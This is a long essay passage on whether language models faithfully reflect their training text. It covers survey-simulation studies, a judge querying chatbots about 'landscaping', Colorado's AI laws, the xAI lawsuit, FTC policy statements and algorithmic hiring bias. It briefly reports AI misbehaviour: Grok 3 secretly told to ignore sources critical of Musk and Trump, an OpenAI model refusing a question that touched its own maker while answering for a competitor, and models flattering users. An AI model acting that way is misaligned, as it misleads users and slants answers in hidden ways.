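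GPT-3 imitated Americans' political responses well overall. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the survey's participants, and its choice matched the participant's own in 87% of cases. In another test, the model and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The model did poorly with independents, matching only 53% of their votes in 2020, when a coin toss would match about half. Argyle and colleagues say their method can't simulate a specific individual. They recommend it for trying out questions and hypotheses before paying for a human survey, and GPT-3's word lists cost $29 to produce.

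### Whose view of a group is in the text?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that worse results should be expected on other subjects, partly because web text rarely states who wrote it. Text that contains the words "blind person" may well be by a sighted writer, so a model told to speak as a blind person may imitate how sighted people describe blind people. The researchers asked 3,200 Americans to answer open questions, some as themselves and some as they imagined a member of another group would, and compared both sets of answers with those of four models.

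When models described what life is like for people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. For White people, the figure on the question about their lives was even higher, at 23 of 24, perhaps because they seldom mention their race but outsiders speaking for them do. The problem mostly disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive. Using a typical name instead of a label often brought answers for Black men and women closer to what they said themselves.

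This result is awkward for anyone who values fidelity to the training text. If sighted people wrote most of the sentences about blind people, a model that repeats the sighted view is reflecting its text faithfully, so making it more faithful would not help.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that models flatten groups. All four models they tested gave less varied answers than people did on almost every measure, and raising the setting that makes output more random produced gibberish before it produced human variety. They blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. That explanation is doubtful for pretraining. If "he" follows a phrase 70% of the time and "she" 30%, the model gets its best score by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the objective rewards the correct spread. All four models had also been through some post-training, although the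 makers of one had removed moralising answers from its examples. Later tests examine pretraining and post-training separately.

### What happens to the spread of answers

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and had them predict each person's answer. Ziaei counted the correct predictions and compared their spread with that of the real answers, where 1 means equally varied and 0 means that everyone gets the same answer. One family of models was available after every stage of training.

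| Stage of training | Correct predictions | Spread (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Then example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| Then pairs of better and worse answers | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Then rewards for checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 |

The pretrained model's answers varied too much. The first stage of post-training removed half of the variety and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the later stages restored almost none of the variety. Ziaei also trained the model from the third row on real survey answers. It then predicted 57.9% of answers correctly, but the spread of its answers fell to 0.50. For Nigeria the spread fell to 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries.

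Always predicting the most popular answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time. Every model in the table was less accurate than that, even with a description of each person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. What these models reflect about groups is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about one member.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, describe the loss more exactly. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 trials. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its answers. They also gave it descriptions of Americans and repeated each survey question 50 times. For 57% of the pairs of person and question, it gave the same answer every time. In a family of Olmo models, the problem worsened with each stage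 of post-training. In another family, further pretraining on computer code and other ordinary text, without instructions, did not cause it.

GPT-4o had information about public opinion that its role-played answers didn't reflect. Jang and colleagues measured what share of simulated answers would have to change to match a real survey. The share was 46% when GPT-4o played one person after another, and 22% when they asked it what percentage of the public would choose each option.

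Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. They distinguish emulation, in which a model answers as one person at a time, from estimation, in which it states how a whole group would answer. They compared three pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. The pretrained models were better at emulation in every comparison, while the post-trained ones were generally better at estimation. When emulating, the pretrained models understated differences between groups, and post-training made them exaggerate those differences instead. If two groups really differed by 20 points, a pretrained model would on average show a difference of about 14 and a post-trained one about 40.

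Pretrained models are not good emulators either. On one of the two measures Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the models beat an even split between the answer options in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, which compared 45 models with 20 collections of human answers on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic games. Predicting an even split between the options scores 0, and matching the human answers perfectly scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Post-training raised scores on questions where people mostly agree but lowered them on questions that divide people. Larger models did better, and the leading models of 2025 are now out of date, so the top score has probably risen. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found meaningful differences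 between human samples and those from the much newer GPT-5.4.

Simulated respondents can be useful when a researcher needs only a rough order. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a set of 57 surveys about toothpaste and similar products, in which a model ranked the products by people's intention to buy them about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model ranked 22 questions by their average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but the full range of answers differed from the human one on 20 of them. A rough order may be enough for a company choosing between two toothpastes, but not for a government that wants to know how many people oppose a policy and who they are, because the models get those details wrong.

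### What ordinary people mean by a word

American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once said in court that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. If a language model could replace that poll, its faithfulness to its training text would be useful to judges.

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted language models about the meaning of "landscaping" while considering *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. Snell's insurance covered landscaping, and the case raised the question of whether that included a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a customer's garden. The court decided the case on another ground, because Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational equipment. Newsom (2024) agreed with the result but described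 his queries in a separate opinion. He had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing such a trampoline counted. ChatGPT's answer was that it could, and the answer from Google's Bard was that it depended on the definition.

His main argument is that the models should be able to predict how people ordinarily use a word because they learn from hundreds of billions of words of text, which he says ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He also thinks that judges who publish the questions they ask a model and its answers would be more open than judges who pick a dictionary definition without explaining why. The method is also cheap, whereas no court can afford to poll the public in every case.

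Newsom acknowledges that people in poor and rural areas write less of what is online, so models may not capture their usage. He replies that dictionaries have the same fault, since their editors also work from written sources. Lawyers might try one question after another until they get the answer they want, but they can also pick the dictionary that suits them. He insists that no judge should simply apply a model's answer to the facts. Judges should treat it as one piece of evidence among several, vary the question, consult more than one model and report all the results.

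Later that year, Newsom returned to the subject in a case about a robber who had threatened people with a gun. The robber's sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" them. This time the models' answers varied when Newsom repeated a question. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024), Newsom thought the variation reflected everyday speech and might make the models better guides to it.

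If 70 people in 100 would call the trampoline landscaping, Newsom's reading requires a model to say yes about 70 times in 100. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o couldn't match proportions in its repeated answers, even when they told it what the proportions were. They didn't test questions about what words mean, but a judge who counts repeated answers may be measuring the model's habits rather than disagreement among speakers. Asking the model to estimate how many people would say yes looks more promising.

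### Developers' choices and the wording of the question

The training text that impressed Newsom is only part of what shapes an answer. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, point out that a judge can't easily question a model that has only been through pretraining. Asked "What is landscaping?", it might continue with "What is hiking?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training teaches it to answer, using examples that come from a small number of researchers and hired workers, and increasingly from other models. Curl and colleagues give the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than Americans do. Much of its post-training data came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is common in formal English.

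Developers can also change answers on purpose. xAI's chatbot Grok 3 at one point had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. xAI said that an employee had added the instruction without asking and that the company had since removed it. Curl and colleagues also found that an OpenAI model refused to give examples of laws that could inspire one aimed at companies like OpenAI, but answered the same question about a competitor. They say that a judge may treat a model as a kind of law clerk, but that judges choose their own clerks and wouldn't accept one who took instructions from OpenAI.

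These cases prove that developers can slant answers about themselves and about politics, but not that anyone has slanted the meaning of an everyday word. It is hard to see who would profit from a broad reading of "landscaping". The danger is greater when the developer or its owner is a party to the case.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models agree with ordinary speakers. They took 138 invented insurance disputes on which about 1,300 Americans had already given their opinion, and put each to 15 models in nine wordings. Some changes were as slight as asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". The models gave the same verdict in all nine wordings for only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. A few wordings contained negatives that would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were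 unanimous for only a third of the pairs.

GPT-4 with the plainest wording did best, agreeing with the majority of people in 83% of the disputes after the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cutoff between its yes and its no. Always answering that the insurance covered the loss would have matched the majority in 61%. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so current ones may well do better. Purushothama and colleagues also raise a doubt that scale alone may not remove. When a judge asks what a word means, the model may be drawing on what people have written *about* the word, in dictionaries and online arguments, rather than on the far more common cases where they simply used it. It would then be summarising the sources that Newsom hoped to improve on.

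Post-training improved the large Llama model's agreement with people, at least with the plainest wording. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' distinction, because a question about what most speakers would understand calls for an estimate.

### What fidelity requires

Anyone who claims that a model reflects its data has to show it. Goldberg conceded in 2021 that the models of the time probably didn't match their text, because they produced common things too often and rare things too seldom, which is called amplification. A faithful model would get the rare cases and the disagreements right as well as the averages. If the purpose is to learn about people, the text must also come from the right people, and improving the model can't ensure that.

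Post-training makes the claim harder to defend. A pretrained model and its post-trained version share the same original text, so when they answer the same kind of question differently, the later training is the likely cause. In the survey tests, when a model speaks as a member of a group, this training removes much of the variety in its answers and exaggerates the differences between groups. But it leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, and can make that knowledge easier to get at by asking directly what people think. So a post-trained model may still describe its text fairly well even when its own answers no longer resemble that text.

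Keller's employer would almost certainly use a post-trained model. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that the companies with the most advanced models don't release the pretrained versions, so the employer couldn't choose the more faithful one. If the model turned Keller down, its developer couldn't defend the answer as merely reflecting what people have written, because the developer's own choices had changed how the model reflects that writing.

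Checking fidelity in the strict sense also requires access to the training text. The survey researchers compared models with people instead, but a mismatch could then come from either the text or the model. Newsom admitted in a footnote that he was unsure what the models had learned from, and called for more transparency. Bender wants more transparency too, but Newsom wants it so that he can rely on the models with more confidence.

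## The claim in American law that correcting outputs makes them less true

The developer choices that weaken a model's fidelity have also become a legal issue in the United States. The Trump administration argues that models' answers become less true when a state pushes developers to correct for discrimination, and that hiding such corrections deceives users. This argument developed largely in response to a Colorado law.

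### Colorado's first law

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which the law blog Byte Back (2026) calls the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company could therefore have defended itself by showing that it took sensible precautions, even if its system still produced some unfair results.

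Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the duty covered only systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision about employment, housing, lending, health care, education or essential government services. If Anna Keller had applied for her job in Colorado, the law would have covered the model that read her CV, but not a chatbot that answered her questions about history.

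Critics later attacked two features of the law. A developer might have had to answer for what its customers foreseeably did with its model. The law also made an exception for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so an employer could have used a model to encourage more women to apply as sluice inspectors. Colorado postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect.

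### The Gemini pictures and two executive orders

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of America's Founding Fathers, and some of the pictures showed Black and Asian people. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

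The altered pictures of the Founding Fathers are the clearest example of a correction that made a model's output less true. Whether a correction has this effect depends on the request. We know from history what the Founding Fathers looked like, but a single picture of "a sluice inspector" could accurately show a man or a woman. Only a long series of pictures could misrepresent how many inspectors are women.

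Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Executive Order 14319), describes the Gemini failure without naming Google. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), quotes the order's ban on models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order objects to ideas including unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are also two common explanations of why training text might be prejudiced.

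The July order affected only what the government bought. The administration also wanted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. But at the start of July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcement, and a later attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the next order as a way around Congress. Kevin Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

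Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14365, in December 2025. It singled out Colorado's law as one that might "force AI models to produce false results" and set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". This wording presupposes that a model's outputs are truthful until somebody changes them.

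### xAI's free-speech argument

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to stop him from enforcing the 2024 law against the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

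The free-speech claim rests on the premise that a model's answers are the developer's expression. xAI says it builds its chatbot Grok to seek objective truth. According to the complaint, Colorado's law would force developers to give up that aim and promote the state's views on disputed subjects such as racial justice. The First Amendment generally bars the government from making people express its opinions, so if answers are speech and the law dictates their content, the law is probably unconstitutional.

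A yes or no on Keller's CV fits awkwardly into this category of speech. American law has long forbidden employers to reject applicants because of their sex, even though a rejection consists of words. The 2024 law covered decisions of this kind and did not cover a chatbot's opinions about racial justice. xAI could reply that it trains one model for all purposes, so a change that makes Grok fairer to job applicants may also alter what it tells everyone else. But as Goldberg argued, a company can often make such a change in its own application without changing the model.

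### The Justice Department's equal-protection argument

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Equal Protection Clause limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex, and the department says Colorado's law pushed companies into doing so on the state's behalf. This argument does not depend on whether a model's output is speech.

Under the law, a deployer had to watch its system's results, assess the risk of unlawful differences between groups and correct those differences. The department says that some differences will always appear, so a company that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear, even if no court has found discrimination. At that point, it says, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar argument about federal employment law in 2009, reasoning that if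 the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass laws that make others do so.

The strength of this claim depends on which difference the company corrects. To close the three-point gap in the sluice inspector audit, the employer has to make the model give the same answer for Anna Keller as for Thomas Keller. The employer must look at sex to find the gap, but the corrected model treats the two alike, which is hard to call discrimination.

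The argument is stronger against pressure to equalise selection rates among real applicants. If 30% of men and 21% of women get interviews, the employer could set a lower cutoff for women, which would treat individuals differently because of their sex. It could also drop the rule against two-year breaks in employment, which would change the outcome for men with breaks as well. Scalia objected even to this second kind of change when an employer makes it because of racial outcomes. On his view, an employer who drops a pointless rule after discovering that it shuts out one race may be acting on race. Many people who accept his objection to quotas would not object to dropping such a rule.

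### A second law and a paused lawsuit

On April 27 the court paused the case at the request of both sides. The attorney general may not even open an investigation into alleged violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. This restriction also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session.

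Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the state exchanged its broad anti-discrimination framework for narrower duties centred on transparency. The new law drops the general duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Moriarty says that it instead holds AI systems to existing federal and state civil rights laws, so Colorado no longer needs its own definition of discrimination for them.

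The new law applies to automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) outlines the duties involved. A developer must give documentation to the companies that use its system. Those companies must give people specific notices, and further disclosures when a decision goes against them. The law also provides for meaningful human review. If Keller lost a job this way in Colorado, the company would owe her an explanation that she has no general right to in many other places.

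Much depends on the details in the draft rules published on August 11, which proposed what the explanations must contain, what makes human review meaningful and when a system materially influences a decision. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the attorney general also asked who is responsible when an employer relies on an outside vendor's tool, and whether developers should have to disclose known limitations in a prescribed way. A public hearing followed on October 26.

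xAI must file its request for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. By mid-November the court's docket contained neither that request nor any ruling on xAI's claims. No judge has therefore decided whether the 2024 law would have forced anyone to produce false results, and since Colorado has repealed it, perhaps none ever will.

### Hidden steering as deception

The FTC published its answer to the December order on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a proposal that was open for public comment until July 31. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version.

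Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which are those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The law firm Spencer Fane explains that a company can deceive people by implication or by telling only part of the truth. The FTC can act even if the practice would fool only a small fraction of consumers, and it doesn't have to weigh the harm against any benefits.

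In applying this rule to AI, the FTC reasons that users expect answers aimed at their own goals, because companies market their systems as tools that give users the best available answer. It concludes that a company misleads users if it secretly steers its system towards some other goal, even to comply with a state law.

This argument is strongest when applied to a hiring tool. Suppose a developer advertises a model that finds the most capable sluice inspectors but, fearing a lawsuit, has secretly trained it to add ten points to every woman's score. An employer who buys the model does not get what the developer promised and cannot tell. The employer may approve of hiring more women and still object to someone else making that choice in secret. The employer might even be breaking the law against disparate treatment without knowing it, and if Keller got the job because of the added points,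 she would not know either.

Under this reasoning, the hidden goal does not have to be left-wing. xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", a slogan the FTC quotes. xAI blamed an employee for Grok 3's instruction to protect Musk and Trump, but a company that deliberately and secretly gave such an instruction would fit the FTC's theory very well.

The proposal allows ordinary design choices. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it takes into account that users also want short, clear and relevant answers and may ask for fiction. Arnold & Porter notes that the proposal exempts hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, though a company may not mislead people about how often they occur. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what people expect, so a sentence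 "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

The FTC's examples are less even-handed. The agency imagines a developer who distorts factual answers to correct "historical injustices", and it predicts that Colorado's new law will lead companies to sacrifice accuracy for "so-called 'equity'". It objects to the law because developers could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their models.

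### The commission gives up disparate impact

A week after the comment period ended, the FTC went further and announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026), dates the announcement to August 7.

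The agency argues on legal grounds that Section 5 contains no rule against discrimination and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, prohibits only intentional discrimination. On moral grounds, it argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so the only reliable protection from claims based on those differences is to balance outcomes by race. It lists the 80% rule of thumb for selection rates among the "suspect methodologies."

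The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment cases against lenders. If a bank's model rejected loan applications under Black-sounding names and accepted the same applications under White-sounding ones, the FTC could act, at least if it found evidence of intent. If the model rejected everyone from certain mostly Black postcodes, the FTC would act only if it suspected that the postcode was a pretext for racial discrimination.

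Other people can still sue over disparate impact. Congress wrote the concept into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and an agency cannot repeal a statute, as American Banker points out in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The August statement also says that it does not preempt state law. An employer whose model rejects people with career breaks may therefore still have to justify that rule in court.

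Together, the two statements put a developer in an odd position. Its customers are still liable for disparate impact in hiring, so they have good reason to want a model that avoids it. But if the developer provides such a model without disclosing this clearly enough, the FTC may accuse the developer of deception.

### Does a model have a truthful starting point?

Public comments on the July proposal attacked the idea that corrections move a model away from the truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, argue that a language model represents patterns in language, not facts about the world. They write that, in the strict technical sense, an accurate language model matches the probabilities in its training text. That text may itself be wrong. A developer also could not return to an earlier, purely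 factual stage, because a model needs post-training to be useful and people decide what that training rewards.

The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), adds that developers have to work to make a model reliable. They must decide, for instance, when it should guess and when it should admit that it doesn't know. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear. Training a model out of that habit makes it more accurate, even though the training steers it away from something users like.

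The sluice inspector example shows that correcting a model's output doesn't always make it less true. Raising the share of women in the model's stories to 50% brought the stories closer to reality. If the developer had aimed for 90%, they would have ended up further from reality than they began. The effect of a correction depends on where the output started and how far the correction moved it, so knowing that a developer made one isn't enough to tell whether the output became more or less true.

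This reply weakens the December order more than the FTC's position. The order describes state laws as altering truthful outputs, so its claim depends on the outputs being truthful before the change. The FTC asks whether a company intentionally produced a worse answer to serve a hidden goal. An investigator could sometimes establish that without a neutral model for comparison, for example from company tests showing that a change made hiring predictions worse and messages explaining why the company went ahead.

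ZwillGen doubts that anyone can identify the best answer in most cases. It asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT chose Albert Einstein as the third, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong. The example is a good argument against a general rule that companies must provide the best output, but a weaker one against a case in which the company itself believed that its output had become worse.

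### Can removing bias make a model more accurate?

In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents people with low incomes, rejects the idea that addressing bias lowers accuracy. It says more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems contradicts the Federal Trade Commission.

ZwillGen gives the example of face recognition. Developers trained early systems mainly on pictures of White men, and the systems recognised White men well and other people badly. Better training data reduced the errors for everyone else. Here the bias consisted of mistakes, so removing it had to improve accuracy. The same would be true of a medical program that missed a disease more often in women.

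Hiring is less simple. In the audit of 1,000 pairs of CVs, the model gave different answers to the two versions in 70 pairs. If an inspector's sex has no bearing on how well they do the job, both versions deserve the same answer, so exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, which makes 70 mistakes. If the developer then trains the model to give both versions the same answer, the decision gap falls to zero. All 70 mistakes disappear if the model always settles on the right answer, but they double to 140 if it always settles on the wrong one.

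Removing a bias can make a hiring model more accurate, but closing the gap between groups doesn't guarantee this, so the developer has to test accuracy separately. The FTC's prediction that fairness must reduce accuracy is equally unproven for any particular model. The harder cases are those in which a real group difference helps to predict something, because a correction may then make the model less accurate. A later section covers these cases.

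### Claims about a model and claims by a model

Moriarty thinks that the FTC's rhetoric goes well beyond its legal argument. The agency's analysis covers only what companies tell consumers about their models, not the models' outputs, yet the proposal reads as though the agency meant to sue companies whose chatbots express progressive opinions. Under the analysis, a company may build as left-wing a chatbot as it likes, as long as it doesn't claim or imply otherwise.

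The difficulty is that the FTC assumes practically every AI company implicitly promises answers free of ideology. Moriarty compares this with *International Harvester*, an old case about tractors whose fuel could spurt out. The agency's staff argued that selling a tractor implies that it is reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commission rejected this argument because it would have left the concept of deception with almost no limits. It treated the silence as unfair instead, which required proof of harm.

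Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the agency cites no survey of what consumers expect. Judging by its own footnotes, consumers may expect different things from different companies. The agency quotes Grok's slogan there, but also Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone who chose Claude because it was safe would have little reason to complain that safety influenced its answers.

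The three groups also turn the free-speech argument against the federal government. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' selection and arrangement of posts as protected expression. If xAI's choices about Grok's answers deserve protection from Colorado, another company's choice to correct its model for bias should get the same protection from the FTC. The agency would presumably reply that it is only policing misleading advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply holds as long as the agency keeps to the narrow theory that Moriarty describes.

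Some critics come from the political right. The libertarian Cato Institute accuses the FTC of making itself an arbiter of truth, and compares the proposal with a warning the agency gave Apple in February 2026 about how Apple News selects stories. The trade group ACT supports enforcement in the clearest cases, where a company knowingly sells a product that doesn't match its claims.

The FTC's proposal was meant to preempt state laws, but Moriarty finds little preemption in it. A federal law can override a state law without saying so if nobody could obey both. But a company could have corrected its model to comply with Colorado's first law and satisfied the FTC by telling users about the correction. The agency must therefore argue that the state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called that doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor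 general. Arnold & Porter thinks the FTC could argue that state laws push developers into changes too complicated to disclose properly. A court would still have to agree, because a policy statement has no legal force of its own.

### What "truthful" can mean for a job or a loan

A recommendation such as "Interview Anna Keller" is neither true nor false in the way that a date is. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF similarly say that accuracy is easy to define for a program that detects disease, because doctors can check its answers, but vaguer for one that judges job applications. The reasons behind a recommendation can still be true or false.

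Some outputs are factual claims. If the model writes that Keller has six years' experience when she has nine, it has made an error, whatever one's view of fairness.

Other outputs are predictions. For example, a lender's model may estimate that an applicant has an 85% chance of repaying. Nobody can check this for one person, who will either repay or not, but if the estimate is accurate, about 85 in every 100 applicants who get it should repay. The lender can check that only for people it lent to, so it may not notice errors about the people it rejected.

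The last ingredient is a decision about what risk to accept. A lender that cares only about money should make the loan if

**p × gain > (1 − p) × loss**

where p is the chance of repayment, the gain is what the lender earns from a repaid loan and the loss is what an unpaid one costs it. If it stands to gain $1,000 or lose $4,000, it should lend whenever p is above 80%. If it stands to lose $9,000, the threshold is 90%. An applicant with an 85% chance gets the loan from the first lender and not from the second, although both believe exactly the same thing about her. A state that made the second lender accept more risk would cost it money, but it wouldn't make anything the lender believes less true.

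Corrections for bias can affect any of these. Raising the estimate for women from 85% to 95% when 85% is right makes the model's estimate false, and the FTC's complaint would be justified if the developer concealed the change. Setting a lower threshold for women does not make any estimate false, though it may well be illegal disparate treatment.

A model told to disregard a fact about someone can give a prediction that is true but less precise. Suppose that 70% of applicants with Keller's qualifications become good inspectors, but only 60% of those who have also taken a two-year break, as she has. A model that ignores the break will give her 70%, which is correct for the larger group but less informative about her. The order of December 2025 would be wrong to call this result false. The FTC could still call it worse if the employer wanted the most precise prediction available and thought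 it was getting one.

But most employers also want to obey the law, and a rule about career breaks may get them into trouble under Title VII. ZwillGen argues that users may just as reasonably expect a system to work as well for them as for other people. An employer who buys a screening tool probably expects it not to discriminate, and might feel far more deceived to learn that it did.

The remaining disagreement is about disclosure. A developer could tell employers that its model ignores career breaks, how much precision the model loses as a result, and why the developer made that choice. Colorado's new law already requires developers to give documentation to the companies that use their systems, and they are free to include this information. Arnold & Porter warns that it is unclear whether the FTC would accept a general statement that a model complies with anti-discrimination law. If the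 developer gave the employer a specific statement before the sale, the agency would have little basis for claiming that anything was hidden.

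## The case for judging a model by its results against human decisions

An employer can learn from a developer's statement how a model treats career breaks, but not whether Anna Keller has a fairer chance with the model than with a recruiter. People who hold the third position think this comparison should decide whether the model is used. They would use it if decisions made with it are fairer and more accurate than decisions made without it, and reject it if the decisions are worse, whatever its training text contained.

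Their reasoning starts from the fact that the employer has to fill the job somehow. In the running example, the model favours men by three percentage points. That looks like a reason to reject it, until the employer finds that its own recruiters favour men by five. On this view the figure that matters is

**change in the gap = decision gap with the model − decision gap without it**

Here the difference is 3 − 5, or −2 points, so women would do better with the model. The employer has to show only that the model improves on the present method. Supporters of waiting would demand evidence that the model's risks are acceptable in themselves.

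The employer also has to compare accuracy, meaning how often each method turns away good inspectors or hires bad ones. The choice is easy if the model does better on either the gap or accuracy and no worse on the other. If it narrows the gap but picks worse inspectors, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a narrower gap, which the results alone can't settle.

### What employers do without a model

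The best evidence about human employers comes from correspondence audits. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, each randomly given a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. Gao and colleagues, who adapted the method for language models, report that White-sounding names in the 2004 experiment received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better CV helped candidates with White-sounding names much more than others. Employers therefore gave less weight to the qualifications of candidates with Black-sounding names, which made their decisions less accurate as well as less fair.

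Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. A Black-sounding name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. This gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation above the average would have a gap of 4.0 points and one the same distance below it would have a gap of 0.2. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* adds that applicants over forty were 0.6 points less likely to hear back.

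Kline and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women on average, but the gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out. Keller would still be at a disadvantage if she applied to a company that favoured men.

These differences make it hard to say in general whether a model is better than people. A model with a two-point gap would do better than the worst of these companies and worse than the best, so each employer would need to measure its own recruiters. Audits also measure only part of what is relevant to the third position. They record who got a reply, but the applicants are invented and never start work, so audits can't show whether the employer chose well.

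### Why a program may be easier to question than a recruiter

Mullainathan later joined the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in arguing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Their article, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), begins with how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A recruiter who turns Keller down can offer respectable reasons and may sincerely believe them. A court cannot return the recruiter to the same state of mind to see how they would judge the same CV with a man's name on it.

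The article discusses a program that an employer trains on its own records to predict something about applicants. Its builder must choose what it predicts, which facts it may use and which past cases it learns from. An investigator can examine each of these choices, then change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. The investigator can also calculate how much accuracy the employer would lose by narrowing a gap between groups of applicants, a trade-off that recruiters make without stating it.

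Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that the resulting formula may be too complicated to read. Rudin sees that as a reason to avoid such programs in high-stakes decisions, but they think an investigator can test a program without being able to read it. They also say these benefits depend on the law requiring companies to keep the data and records an investigator needs.

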